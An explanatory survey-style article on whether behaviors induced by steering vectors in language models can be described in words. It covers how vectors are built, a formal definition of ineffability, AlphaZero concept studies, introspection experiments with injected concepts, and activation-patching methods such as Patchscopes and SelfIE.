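# Putting Steering Vectors into Words: Testing Whether a Steered Behavior Was Beyond Description

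## Steering vectors and what it means for a target to be ineffable

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations to change how the model behaves. The model's weights and prompt stay the same. People have used such vectors to shift the sentiment of generated text, to make a model refuse more or fewer requests, and to change many other traits. Often the researcher builds the vector from examples of the behavior because collecting them is easier than writing a good description. The vector can therefore work before anyone has put into words what it does. If attempts to describe the behavior then fail, it may be beyond description, or the attempts may have failed for a more ordinary reason.

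### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The network has a sequence of layers, each of which computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the stream determines the probabilities of the next token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the stream has 768 numbers at each position and passes through 12 layers.

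Steering changes the stream at one chosen layer:

h → h + αv

Here h is the stream at that layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Take a toy stream of three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and a vector v = (1, 0, −0.5). With α = 2, the new stream is (2.5, −1.0, 1.0). Suppose a later layer measures formality by subtracting the third number from the first, and a positive result pushes toward formal wording. The result is −1.5 without steering and +1.5 with it, so the wording changes from informal to formal. With α = 0.5, the result is −0.75, which is still informal, and the wording may not visibly change. With α = 20, the stream becomes (20.5, −1.0, −8.0), nearly ten times its original length, and the other information it carried about the text is now a small part of it.

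Real vectors show the same pattern. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, had GPT-2 reproduce a restaurant review, "the taste is excellent!", while adding increasing multiples of a vector for negative sentiment. At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, the sentence did not change. At 1.5, the model repeated "bitter taste", and at 2.0 it wrote "the taste is unpleasant." They found that higher strengths generally made the output less fluent.

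### Two ways to build the vector

The simpler recipe needs two sets of texts, one with the behavior and one without. The builder runs the model on both, records the stream at the chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over examples with the behavior) − (mean of h over examples without it)

Suppose the behavior is the patience of a good teacher. Two patient explanations give activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1), and two curt ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). The difference-in-means vector is (3, −1). Subtraction cancels what the two sets share but keeps every average difference between them, so the −1 may have nothing to do with patience.

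The other recipe treats the vector as something to train. Subramani and colleagues froze GPT-2, started from a random vector z, and adjusted z by gradient descent to maximize the log-probability of a chosen sentence x:

maximize over z: Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

At each step the procedure computes how a small change in z would alter the probability of every token in the sentence, then moves z in the direction that makes the sentence more likely. They trained one vector per sentence, but summing the same objective over many example responses would give a vector for a behavior. They scored the regenerated sentences with BLEU-4, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 100 is a perfect match. Sentences scored 100 when the vector was added in the middle layers at every position, 34 when it was added at the input embeddings, and 7 when it was added just before the output.

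Neither recipe requires a description, and neither leads to a unique vector. When Subramani and colleagues started from eight different random seeds per sentence, they got eight different vectors, and for 63 of 64 sentences all eight reproduced the text perfectly. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Tübingen, Braun (2025) built vectors from contrasting examples and found that different prompt formats gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well. So a description has to capture the change in the model's behavior, and the vector's exact numbers matter less.

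### Target, effect and description

The target is the behavior that the vector's builder wanted. The effect is what the vector actually changes in the model's outputs. A description is any text that a person or model offers as an account of that effect. People easily confuse the three because they match when the vector works as intended and the description is accurate.

In the patient teacher case, suppose the patient examples were also much longer than the curt ones, and the resulting vector makes answers longer but no more patient. A researcher who describes it as "answers at greater length" is right about the effect, even though the builder was aiming for patience. A researcher who studies the examples and writes "explains patiently, as a good teacher would" has described the target correctly but is wrong about the effect. If the unsteered model is prompted with that second description,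 it may well become patient, and the description will look like a failure in any comparison with the steered model. If the builder then fixes the examples so that the vector does produce patience, the effect matches the target and "answers at greater length" is no longer an accurate description.

Such mismatches are common enough to worry about. Braun reports that steering vectors often work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular inputs, and that earlier researchers found some behaviors they could not steer at all. Comparing a description with a vector can only measure the vector's effect, so it can support a claim that the target was ineffable only if someone separately checks that the vector produced the behavior its builder intended.

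### A definition that can fail

The word "ineffable" is too vague to test, because almost nothing is ineffable if a description can be any length. One could paste the builder's whole collection of examples into the prompt and call it a description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper that argues for inventing new words to talk with AI systems, concede that any concept may have a natural-language description, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one". A claim that a target is ineffable therefore needs to specify a length limit. It also needs to specify the reader, since a chess grandmaster may know exactly what to do from a sentence that means nothing to a beginner, and two language models can differ in the same way. Finally, it needs to specify how closely a description must reproduce the behavior, because few will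 reproduce it exactly.

With these fixed, a target is ineffable for a reader R, at a limit of L tokens and a tolerance ε, if every text d of at most L tokens satisfies

S(R, d) < S(v) − ε

where S scores how strongly the target behavior appears, S(v) is the score of the steered model, and S(R, d) is the score of the reader working from the text alone. (A related measure, the recovery score, gives the share of the steered change that a description brings back.) Suppose judges rate patience from 1 to 10, the unsteered model gets 2, the steered model gets 8, and the tolerance is 1. A description succeeds if it brings the reader to 7. If the best possible text of 50 tokens reaches 5 and the best of 500 reaches 7.5, the target is ineffable at 50 tokens and perfectly describable at 500. Someone who says "you can't put it into words" could mean either.

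The definition also separates targets that merely lack a name from other cases that ordinary talk lumps with them. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the Korean word "jeong", an affection that develops only over time, can mix love with hate, and is expressed through experience. They write that translating it as "affection" does not do it justice. But the description above, at about twenty words, gives an English reader some of its meaning. The lack of a single word is therefore evidence of ineffability only when descriptions are limited to one word.

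Other targets can be stated clearly, but the reader cannot carry out the instruction. In the same paper, the researchers asked Gemma, a small open model from Google, for answers within a stated range of lengths, such as 600 to 1,000 words. It never complied on their test instructions. They then replaced the word "ensure" in the request with a new token whose embedding they had trained on examples of compliance, and many more answers fell within the range. The original request had already stated the range in terms any person would have understood. By definition, the target would still count as ineffable *for Gemma* if every other wording failed too, which is a good reason to try a second reader before concluding anything about language.

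A description can work on a model even if it makes no sense to people. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained a new token to make Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms of the token. One synonym was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened the answers of Gemini, a larger Google model. English speakers wouldn't normally read "lack" as a request for brevity. People can still state this target in ordinary words, so only the description is alien. If *every* short working description of a target were like this, the target would be ineffable for human readers but describable for the model.

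### Why anyone expects such targets

The position paper begins with two overlapping sets, H for the concepts humans have and M for those machines have. People understand the concepts in H but not M, while the model does not, and a builder might have to supply examples of them because the model has no word for them that an instruction could use. The concepts in M but not H are ones for which people have no words. Hewitt and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and which, they write, rests on a concept that nobody has yet understood. They expect the gap to widen as systems become more capable.

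They state that the difference between human and machine concepts is a premise of the paper, and their concession about long descriptions limits what follows from it. They argue that without the word "house", we would have to explain what a house is every time we mentioned one, which would be slow, and we could not form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new vocabulary. It gives reason to expect many targets to be ineffable in a short description, but much less reason to expect any to remain ineffable in a page-long one.

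The best evidence that machine concepts can lie outside human knowledge comes from chess. AlphaZero is a program that learned the game only by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in its activations without deciding beforehand what they should be. For a given position they took the line of play that the search preferred and several inferior lines. They then solved for the sparsest vector v whose product with the activations was at least as high along the preferred line as along the others:

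minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are activations from the preferred and the inferior lines. To keep only vectors whose concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions exemplifying each concept and checked whether it improved on new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the rest by dropping vectors that activations from human games could reconstruct as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could.

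These are steering vectors in all but name. In an earlier preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, nudged AlphaZero's activations toward a concept vector with the formula

z → (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

which blends in a rescaled copy of v, and β sets its size. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles that called for the concept, provided the vector was of good quality. They ran this check on familiar human themes such as vacating a square, so it supports the method and says nothing directly about the new concepts.

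For the new concepts, they worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players never received a label or an explanation.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
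| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Across 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may partly have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They did not have a comparison group study unrelated AlphaZero positions, which would have helped to settle this.

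The experiment tentatively shows that examples can teach an expert a concept before anyone can describe it well. It does not show that the concept is ineffable. Schut and colleagues did write descriptions, including one of a concept that seems to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They warn that such explanations may not capture the concepts' full depth, but they gave no player a written description, so we don't know how much one would have helped. AlphaZero's knowledge also partly overlaps with human knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

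### What one success or one failure can prove

Calling a target ineffable means claiming that no text within the length limit can reproduce it. A single description that works therefore refutes the claim for that reader, length and tolerance, whether a person, the steered model or a blind search produced it. This holds only if the score measures the target. For example, a description that reproduces the long-windedness of the failed teacher vector doesn't show that patience can be described.

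A description that fails rules out only that text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but no procedure will try more than a tiny fraction of the sensible ones. In one of their neologism experiments, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a token to make Gemma use the word "like" very often. The token closed 103% of the gap between the model's normal behavior and the training examples, slightly overshooting them. A description assembled from Gemma's own answers about the token closed only 32%. Yet the target behavior can be described in half a line, and the training examples came from a stronger model that had been instructed to write that way.

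Failure to describe a steering vector's target can still be some evidence that the target is ineffable. The evidence is stronger when many attempts using different methods have failed, and when those methods have produced good descriptions for other vectors in the same model whose targets were easy to state. It is weaker until we can rule out a poor vector, a poor describer, or a reader unable to do what the description says.

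## Asking a model to describe a vector while it is being steered

The simplest way to get a description of a steering vector is to ask the model for one and add the vector while it answers. A researcher can ask whether the model notices anything unusual, what concept someone has injected, or what instruction would make an ordinary model behave this way. The method needs no training or second model. Its weakness is that the vector also changes the words of the answer.

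### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models, the newest of them Opus 4.1 from 2025, using a technique he calls concept injection. To make a vector for the word "dust", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust." and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer. He then subtracted the average of the same measurement over other random words. The result is a difference-in-means vector with a single positive example.

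In the main experiment, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the answer.

Lindsey sets four conditions for a genuine report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the model's internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must also influence the report internally, because a model that has already written "dust" three times can work out the answer by reading its own text, as anyone else could. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it has a thought about dust, not just have a tendency to say "dust". Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this last condition. A judge model counted a trial as a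 success if the steered model answered coherently, claimed a detection before using the concept's word, and named the right concept.

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and the rest gave no usable description. Without a vector, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials. A blind guess at one word out of thousands would almost never be right, so the successes carry information about the vector.

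The success rate peaked sharply at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually denied noticing weaker injections, while stronger ones made the concept dominate its answers. Under a strong "vegetables" vector, for example, it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Some answers showed the vector's effect without reporting it. Under an "ocean" vector, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer, the model wrote the word in the middle of a denial, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters. The report was correct, but a reader of the same text could have made it.

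Lindsey also built a few vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. One came from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 described it as related to loudness or shouting. He counts this as correct, which seems fair for a test of recognition. But the instruction "write as if shouting" might produce exclamation marks and angry content instead of capitals, so a description can be accurate enough to identify a vector without being able to reproduce its effect.

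### A correct word without a report

The main confound is leakage, meaning that the vector may put the concept's name into the answer directly. Suppose an unsteered model gives "bread" a probability of 0.1% after the words "The thought is about", and a bread vector raises the model's internal score for that word by 6. The odds of "bread" then grow by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, so the model gives the right answer about 29% of the time without examining its own state.

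For a noun like "bread", a correct description is useful even if it comes from leakage. But leakage produces the right word only when the vector's effect includes making the model say the word that describes it. A vector that makes explanations patient would also make the model's answer patient, but the answer might never contain the word "patient" or anything equivalent. If the successes with nouns come from leakage, we should expect few of them to carry over to behaviors, though more might if the model can read its internal state.

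A yes-or-no question about whether the model detects an injected thought keeps the concept's name out of the answer, but the vector might make the model say "yes" to everything. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Small models can fail this check completely. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared a question about an injected thought with a factual question whose answer was no, across 40 combinations of layer and strength. Injection raised the score for "yes" almost identically on both questions (correlation 0.999), so the apparent detection was only a bias toward agreeing.

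Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried questions closer to the real one on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest models with public weights. At many layers, the steered models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, the models answered yes to the real question more often than to these, so they still showed some detection. But a yes from a steered model is much weaker evidence of detection than the absence of false alarms in unsteered trials would suggest.

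A model might also claim to detect an injection because that gives it an excuse to talk about the concept. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) told models that they would be rewarded for detecting an injection but penalized for mentioning any concept. Gemma and Qwen still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives.

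Steering with random vectors tests whether any disturbance can prompt a model to report one. Lindsey had to make random vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before Opus 4.1 detected any, and it then detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave for random vectors and for concept vectors with their sign reversed, such as "water" and "Pennsylvania", showed no pattern. A model can therefore give a specific, fluent description of a vector that has no known meaning, and readers can't tell this from the description alone.

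The most direct control is to inject the vector only at earlier positions and remove it before the answer begins. Traces of the vector remain because a transformer stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed, and later tokens draw on them. When Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen, detection hardly changed. The model named the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or deeper, but they found no significant difference at layers 20 to 40. Much of the correct naming at the deeper layers therefore depended on applying the vector during the answer.

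### Noticing that something is there

The open models detected injections far more often than they identified the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts, and the table gives their results from the best layer for each measure. The Gemma rows come from Macar and colleagues, who also removed a direction associated with refusing requests from the model's activations.

| Model | Claimed an injection | Named the concept | False positives |
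|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", and the rest tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words, whatever the concept was. If the model had partial access to the concept, one would expect more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and right ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and that it makes a default guess unless the steering causes it to say the right word.

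The circuit that Macar and colleagues traced in Gemma fits this account. Components soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions. Different concepts activate different early components, but these suppress a shared set of later components that otherwise make the answer "no" more likely. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Latent Introspection* that more specific information gets through. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during an earlier turn and removed the vector before asking about it. The model had to choose from a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order, so a bias toward saying "death" would not by itself produce the right digit. They read the choice from a layer near the end of the network. At best, the readout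 carried 1.66 bits of information out of a possible 3.17, roughly enough to narrow nine candidates down to three. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald object that such a result shows only that the vector's effects persist, not that the model recognized them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point, and add that the readout was most informative under prompts where the model could not tell injected trials from normal ones. The list is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants a description, because somebody had to write the nine candidates beforehand. Choosing the right description from a list is much easier than producing one for a behavior nobody has managed to describe.

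Both groups give good reasons not to read much into a denial, since a model that reports nothing may still have received a vector it could describe. In the Qwen model, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3% under a plain prompt. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might detect its earlier internal states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. A vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", worked well even without the document. In a Llama model, however, the same document made accuracy worse. The jump in the last row of the table also suggests that models fail to report vectors partly because of a trained habit of refusal.

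### Training a model to report

Training might help if the obstacle is that models seldom report what they could detect. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to say whether a vector was present and which concept it represented. They used 500 concepts and injected each vector only at the last token of the prompt. A quarter of the training examples paired a real vector with a prompt suggesting the wrong concept, and others contained random noise or no vector.

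On 121 concepts absent from training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% correctly. No model produced false positives on clean trials, but results varied widely between models, and Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3% detection and 29.1% correct naming. Gemma 2 9B's naming accuracy fell to 70% when the preceding text suggested a different concept.

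Rivera and Africa then tested vectors they had computed in other ways, all scaled to the same length. The last column below gives their cosine similarity to the difference-in-means vectors used in training. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

| How they computed the vector | Detected | Similarity to training vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between cluster centers (k-means) | 96% | 0.91 |
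| Logistic regression | 91% | 0.86 |
| Ridge regression | 64% | 0.70 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 9% | 0.24 |
| Independent component analysis | 3% | 0.29 |
| Principal component analysis | 1% | 0.29 |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.00 |

Training thus produced a detector for one family of directions. This is a serious limitation because Subramani and colleagues found that different vectors can have the same effect, so a trained model might report one and miss another. The failures don't mean that such vectors are inherently unreadable. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues built theirs by principal component analysis, and a Qwen model without this training still carried enough information to identify several of the concepts, though they injected the vectors across 22 layers at considerable strength.

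Fine-tuning also changes the model that the vector acts on. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Vectors meant to induce a wrong factual answer succeeded in 14.1% of trials before training and 39.6% after. The trained model's description of a vector may therefore fit the vector's effect on that model better than its effect on the original model.

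### What else is in a concept vector

Each of these vectors depends on both its word and its contrast set, the other words whose average activation Lindsey subtracted. Suppose "justice" gives the activation (0, 5) and "bread" gives (4, 2). If the contrast set has mean (1, 2), their vectors are (−1, 3) and (3, 0). If the mean is (3, 1) instead, they are (−3, 4) and (1, 1). A model's report might therefore partly reflect the choice of contrast words, even though the model wasn't asked about them.

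Changing the contrast set shifts every vector by the same amount, here (−2, 1), so the shift alone cannot explain why a model outputs "dust" under one vector and "poetry" under another. It could more easily explain a general tendency to detect something. The shift will be small between two large random samples of words, because their averages will be close, but not between sets that contain different kinds of words. Rivera and Africa subtracted an average over 152 everyday things such as chairs, bottles and shirts, so their vector for an abstract noun probably also includes whatever separates abstract ideas from ordinary objects. The answer "something abstract" would then be partly right, but a judge looking for one noun would mark it wrong. Lindsey warns that his vectors may carry meanings he did not intend. Rebuilding the same vectors with several contrast sets and comparing the model's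 reports would show how much the choice of set matters.

### Describing what a steered model sees

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to models that accept images. In these models, a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, and a language model uses those vectors to answer questions. They took directions, called features, from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. To describe a feature, they gave the model a blank white image, added the feature's direction at every position in the encoder, and asked the language model what it saw.

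This arrangement reduces the leakage problem because the vector acts on the image side and reaches the language model only as visual input. The model also only has to describe visual input, as it was trained to do, rather than its own processing. Random vectors of the same length produced much worse descriptions, so the results did not come from the prompt alone.

One score used an image generator to draw pictures from each description. It measured the probability that such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did, where chance is 0.5. In Gemma 3, descriptions from steering alone scored 0.675. Descriptions based on the five images that activated the feature most scored 0.723 or 0.791, depending on how the researchers marked the active regions. Combining the images with steering raised these scores to 0.788 and 0.838.

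Steering alone produced worse descriptions than showing the model a feature's top images, but it avoided describing objects that merely appear alongside the feature. For one feature, the model that saw the top images described a bird on a branch among blossoms, while the steered model described a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. The bird probably often appeared with the branches. Ferrando and colleagues also found that descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, with the features and the encoder unchanged. Some of the smaller models' failures must therefore have come from the language model's limited ability to describe the features.

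### Why single words are the easy cases

The visual descriptions are a phrase or a sentence long, but nearly all the success rates for text models come from single words. Lederman and Mahowald deliberately chose common English nouns for the 771 concepts they added to Lindsey's 50. Such a concept already has a name, the vector may push the model toward saying it, and a judge can easily check the answer. The targets need not be physical objects, since Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but these concepts also have one-word names.

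Lindsey leaves open whether models could report injected propensities or preferences, but he cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a model came to prefer risky choices through a steering vector alone and showed awareness of this preference. That is closer to a behavior, though "risk-seeking" is again a ready-made label.

If a behavior has no label, the model can be asked what instruction would produce it, but a useful answer might need several sentences, and the vector can interfere with each one. A vector that makes answers terse may cut the description short, and one that encourages flattery may make the description flattering. Removing the vector before the model answers avoids this, but in Qwen it also reduced naming at the deeper layers, even when the answer was a single noun. A success rate of 20% or 71% on nouns therefore gives little idea of how often a steered model could describe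 a behavior that the vector's builder could not put into words.

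## Patching a vector into an explanation prompt

When a researcher asks a steered model about a vector, the vector also affects the answer. Another method is to write a question with a gap in it, put the vector in the gap, and let the model finish the answer without adding the vector there too. The model only has to treat the vector like a word it has just read, rather than notice something unusual about itself.

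### How the model reads the placeholder

Suppose an explanation prompt asks for the meaning of the word "X" and ends with the start of an answer, "The meaning of the word X is". The model runs normally until a chosen layer, where the researcher overwrites the residual stream at the position of "X" with the vector v. In the layers that follow, later positions take in information from v as they would from any other word. The model then completes the sentence token by token, perhaps starting with "calm", with the vector still in place. The researcher reads the result as a description of v.

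Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave this procedure a general notation. On the source side is (S, i, M, ℓ): a model M reads a source prompt S, and the researcher takes the activation h at position i and layer ℓ. On the target side is (T, i\*, f, M\*, ℓ\*): the explanation prompt T, the position i\* of the placeholder, a mapping f, the model M\* that writes the explanation, and the layer ℓ\* where the patch goes in. The patch itself is

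h̄(i\*, ℓ\*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

where the bar marks an activation in the second run. The simplest f leaves h unchanged. M and M\* can be the same model, or a stronger model can explain a weaker one. To read a steering vector, the researcher puts v in the place of h.

One target prompt that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used is a series of words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, ending in a placeholder. The model tends to repeat whatever the placeholder contains. From layer 10 onward, this prompt predicted the model's eventual next token better than methods that turn an activation directly into word probabilities. Other prompts were meant to elicit a particular fact, such as the capital of "X". Without any training data, these beat trained classifiers on six of twelve tasks. The researchers used a third kind, meant to elicit a description, to follow the last word of "Alexander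 the Great" through the layers. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally the king.

They warn that the layers after the patch can add information. If an activation contains little more than "king of Macedon", the description can still mention the conquest of Persia, which the model learned about in training. So a detail in the description may not come from the vector.

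Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, proposed a way to tell the two apart. Their prompt presents the placeholder as a message from the user and begins the reply with an offer to summarize it. For each word tᵢ of the resulting summary, they calculate

relevance(tᵢ) = p(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words, patch) − p(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The word "Everest" might have a probability of 0.70 with the patch and 0.01 without it, which gives a relevance of 0.69. Once the model has written "Mount Everest is a popular", the word "tourist" might have a probability of 0.40 with the patch and 0.38 without it. Its relevance is only 0.02, so the model probably predicted the word from the ones before it. The same calculation works for a steering vector and requires one extra run of the model.

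Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 70B with short passages from a text game. The model had to identify which of two states an object was in from a patched activation alone. It was right 60–80% of the time, about as often as a linear classifier trained on 100 labeled examples. Smaller models did worse, partly because they sometimes did not answer the question as asked. The 7B model gave an answer other than the two options 27% of the time, compared with 4% for the 70B model, so some failed descriptions are failures to follow instructions.

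### Why a steering vector is harder to read

The activations in those experiments came from a model reading text, so each was a complete state of the residual stream. A difference-in-means vector is the gap between two average states, such as the (3, −1) of the patient teacher. If the second number is positive in every state the model produces, a placeholder containing (3, −1) is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. *Patchscopes* readings carry some risk of this mismatch even with ordinary activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, names it as a key limitation of the method.

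An ordinary activation also has its own length, while a difference has no natural scale. The vectors (3, −1) and (30, −10) point the same way, and the researcher can't tell from the subtraction which to patch in. The strength that worked for steering doesn't settle it either, because it suits a vector added to a full stream, not one that replaces it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) patches in the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It rescales the difference to the typical length of an activation at that layer, then searches for a further multiplier λ. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) later used the same procedure, keeping its 30 values of λ and three different prompts.

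Adding the vector to the placeholder's own activation r, instead of overwriting it, avoids part of the problem. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, use the rule

r → r + ‖r‖ v/‖v‖

which makes the added part exactly as long as r. If r = (3, 4), which has length 5, then v = (2, 0) gives (8, 4), and so does v = (20, 0). The placeholder keeps its ordinary contents and the original length of v no longer matters. They use the rule to feed vectors to a model trained to write texts whose activations point the same way. A judge model then had to pick the concept behind a steering vector out of ten candidates. For one set of 334 vectors, it was right 95.8% of the time with texts from the trained model and 19.5% with texts from the untrained one.

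Another difficulty is that steering and explanation may work best at different layers. A builder may choose layer 20 for a steering vector because adding it there changes the behavior, but researchers usually insert the vector into an explanation prompt at an early layer. Chen and colleagues used layer 3 of 80 and found that accuracy was generally higher when they inserted activations before layer 20. They suggest that a late insertion leaves too few layers to carry the information to the answer. But a vector from layer 20 inserted at layer 3 passes through 17 layers that would never normally process it, and these may change it or process it as if it represented something else. A vector that makes explanations patient may also do so only through what the layers after 20 compute from it, in which case its direction alone might not resemble any word for patience.

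### Fluent answers at the wrong scale

Researchers have studied the problem of scale mostly with sparse-autoencoder features, the kind of direction that Ferrando and colleagues added to image encoders. A feature is active only on texts whose activations the autoencoder uses it to reconstruct. Like a steering vector, a feature has a direction but no meaningful length.

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) patched features from Gemma 2B into a question about the meaning of "X" at layer 2. When a feature's scale was too low, the model gave contradictory explanations. When it was too high, the explanations became generic, such as a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific". The useful range lay between these and varied by feature.

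The example below comes from *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), in which Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues patched a feature of Llama 3.3 70B into a similar prompt. The feature responds to event handlers, code that runs when something happens, such as a click. To score each description, they asked the model to write short conversations that fit it and counted how many activated the feature, a method they call generation scoring.

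| Scale | Description | Conversations that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "a small hill or mound of earth" | 0% |
| 2.0 | a device or system that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| 3.0 | a formal meeting or gathering | 3% |

All three are good dictionary definitions, but only the second relates to the feature, and a reader who saw just one could not tell whether it was right. Disagreement between scales is a useful warning, though agreement proves little if the model gives the same generic answer at each scale.

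Kharlapenko and colleagues looked inside the model for signs that a scale was good. One was the cosine similarity between the feature and the residual stream at the end of the prompt, which should be higher if the model has picked up the feature. This similarity kept rising as the scale increased, even after the explanations had become generic. The other was the entropy of the first word of the answer, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible words. Entropy often dipped near the best scale, but it was usually lowest at a scale that was too small. A weighted combination of the two ranked the best scale in its top three much more often than either measure alone.

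They then compared the results with labels that GPT-3.5 had written from texts that activated each feature. A judge model found agreement for 51% of features when given explanations at all 32 scales, and for 54% when given only the top three. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. Under a lenient standard, only the patched explanation was right in 33 cases and only the GPT-3.5 label in 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21.

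The standards gave different results because the method tends to recover a word's meaning instead of the word. One feature was active on words beginning with "char", and the model explained it as giving a gift, apparently because of "charity". A prompt asking the model to *repeat* "X" did better. Many steered behaviors concern form, such as a preference for short sentences or for the letter "j", and a prompt that asks about meaning may lead the model away from describing them. The placeholder can also cause errors. A commenter on the post noticed explanations about letters of the alphabet at high scales and traced them to the "X" in the prompt.

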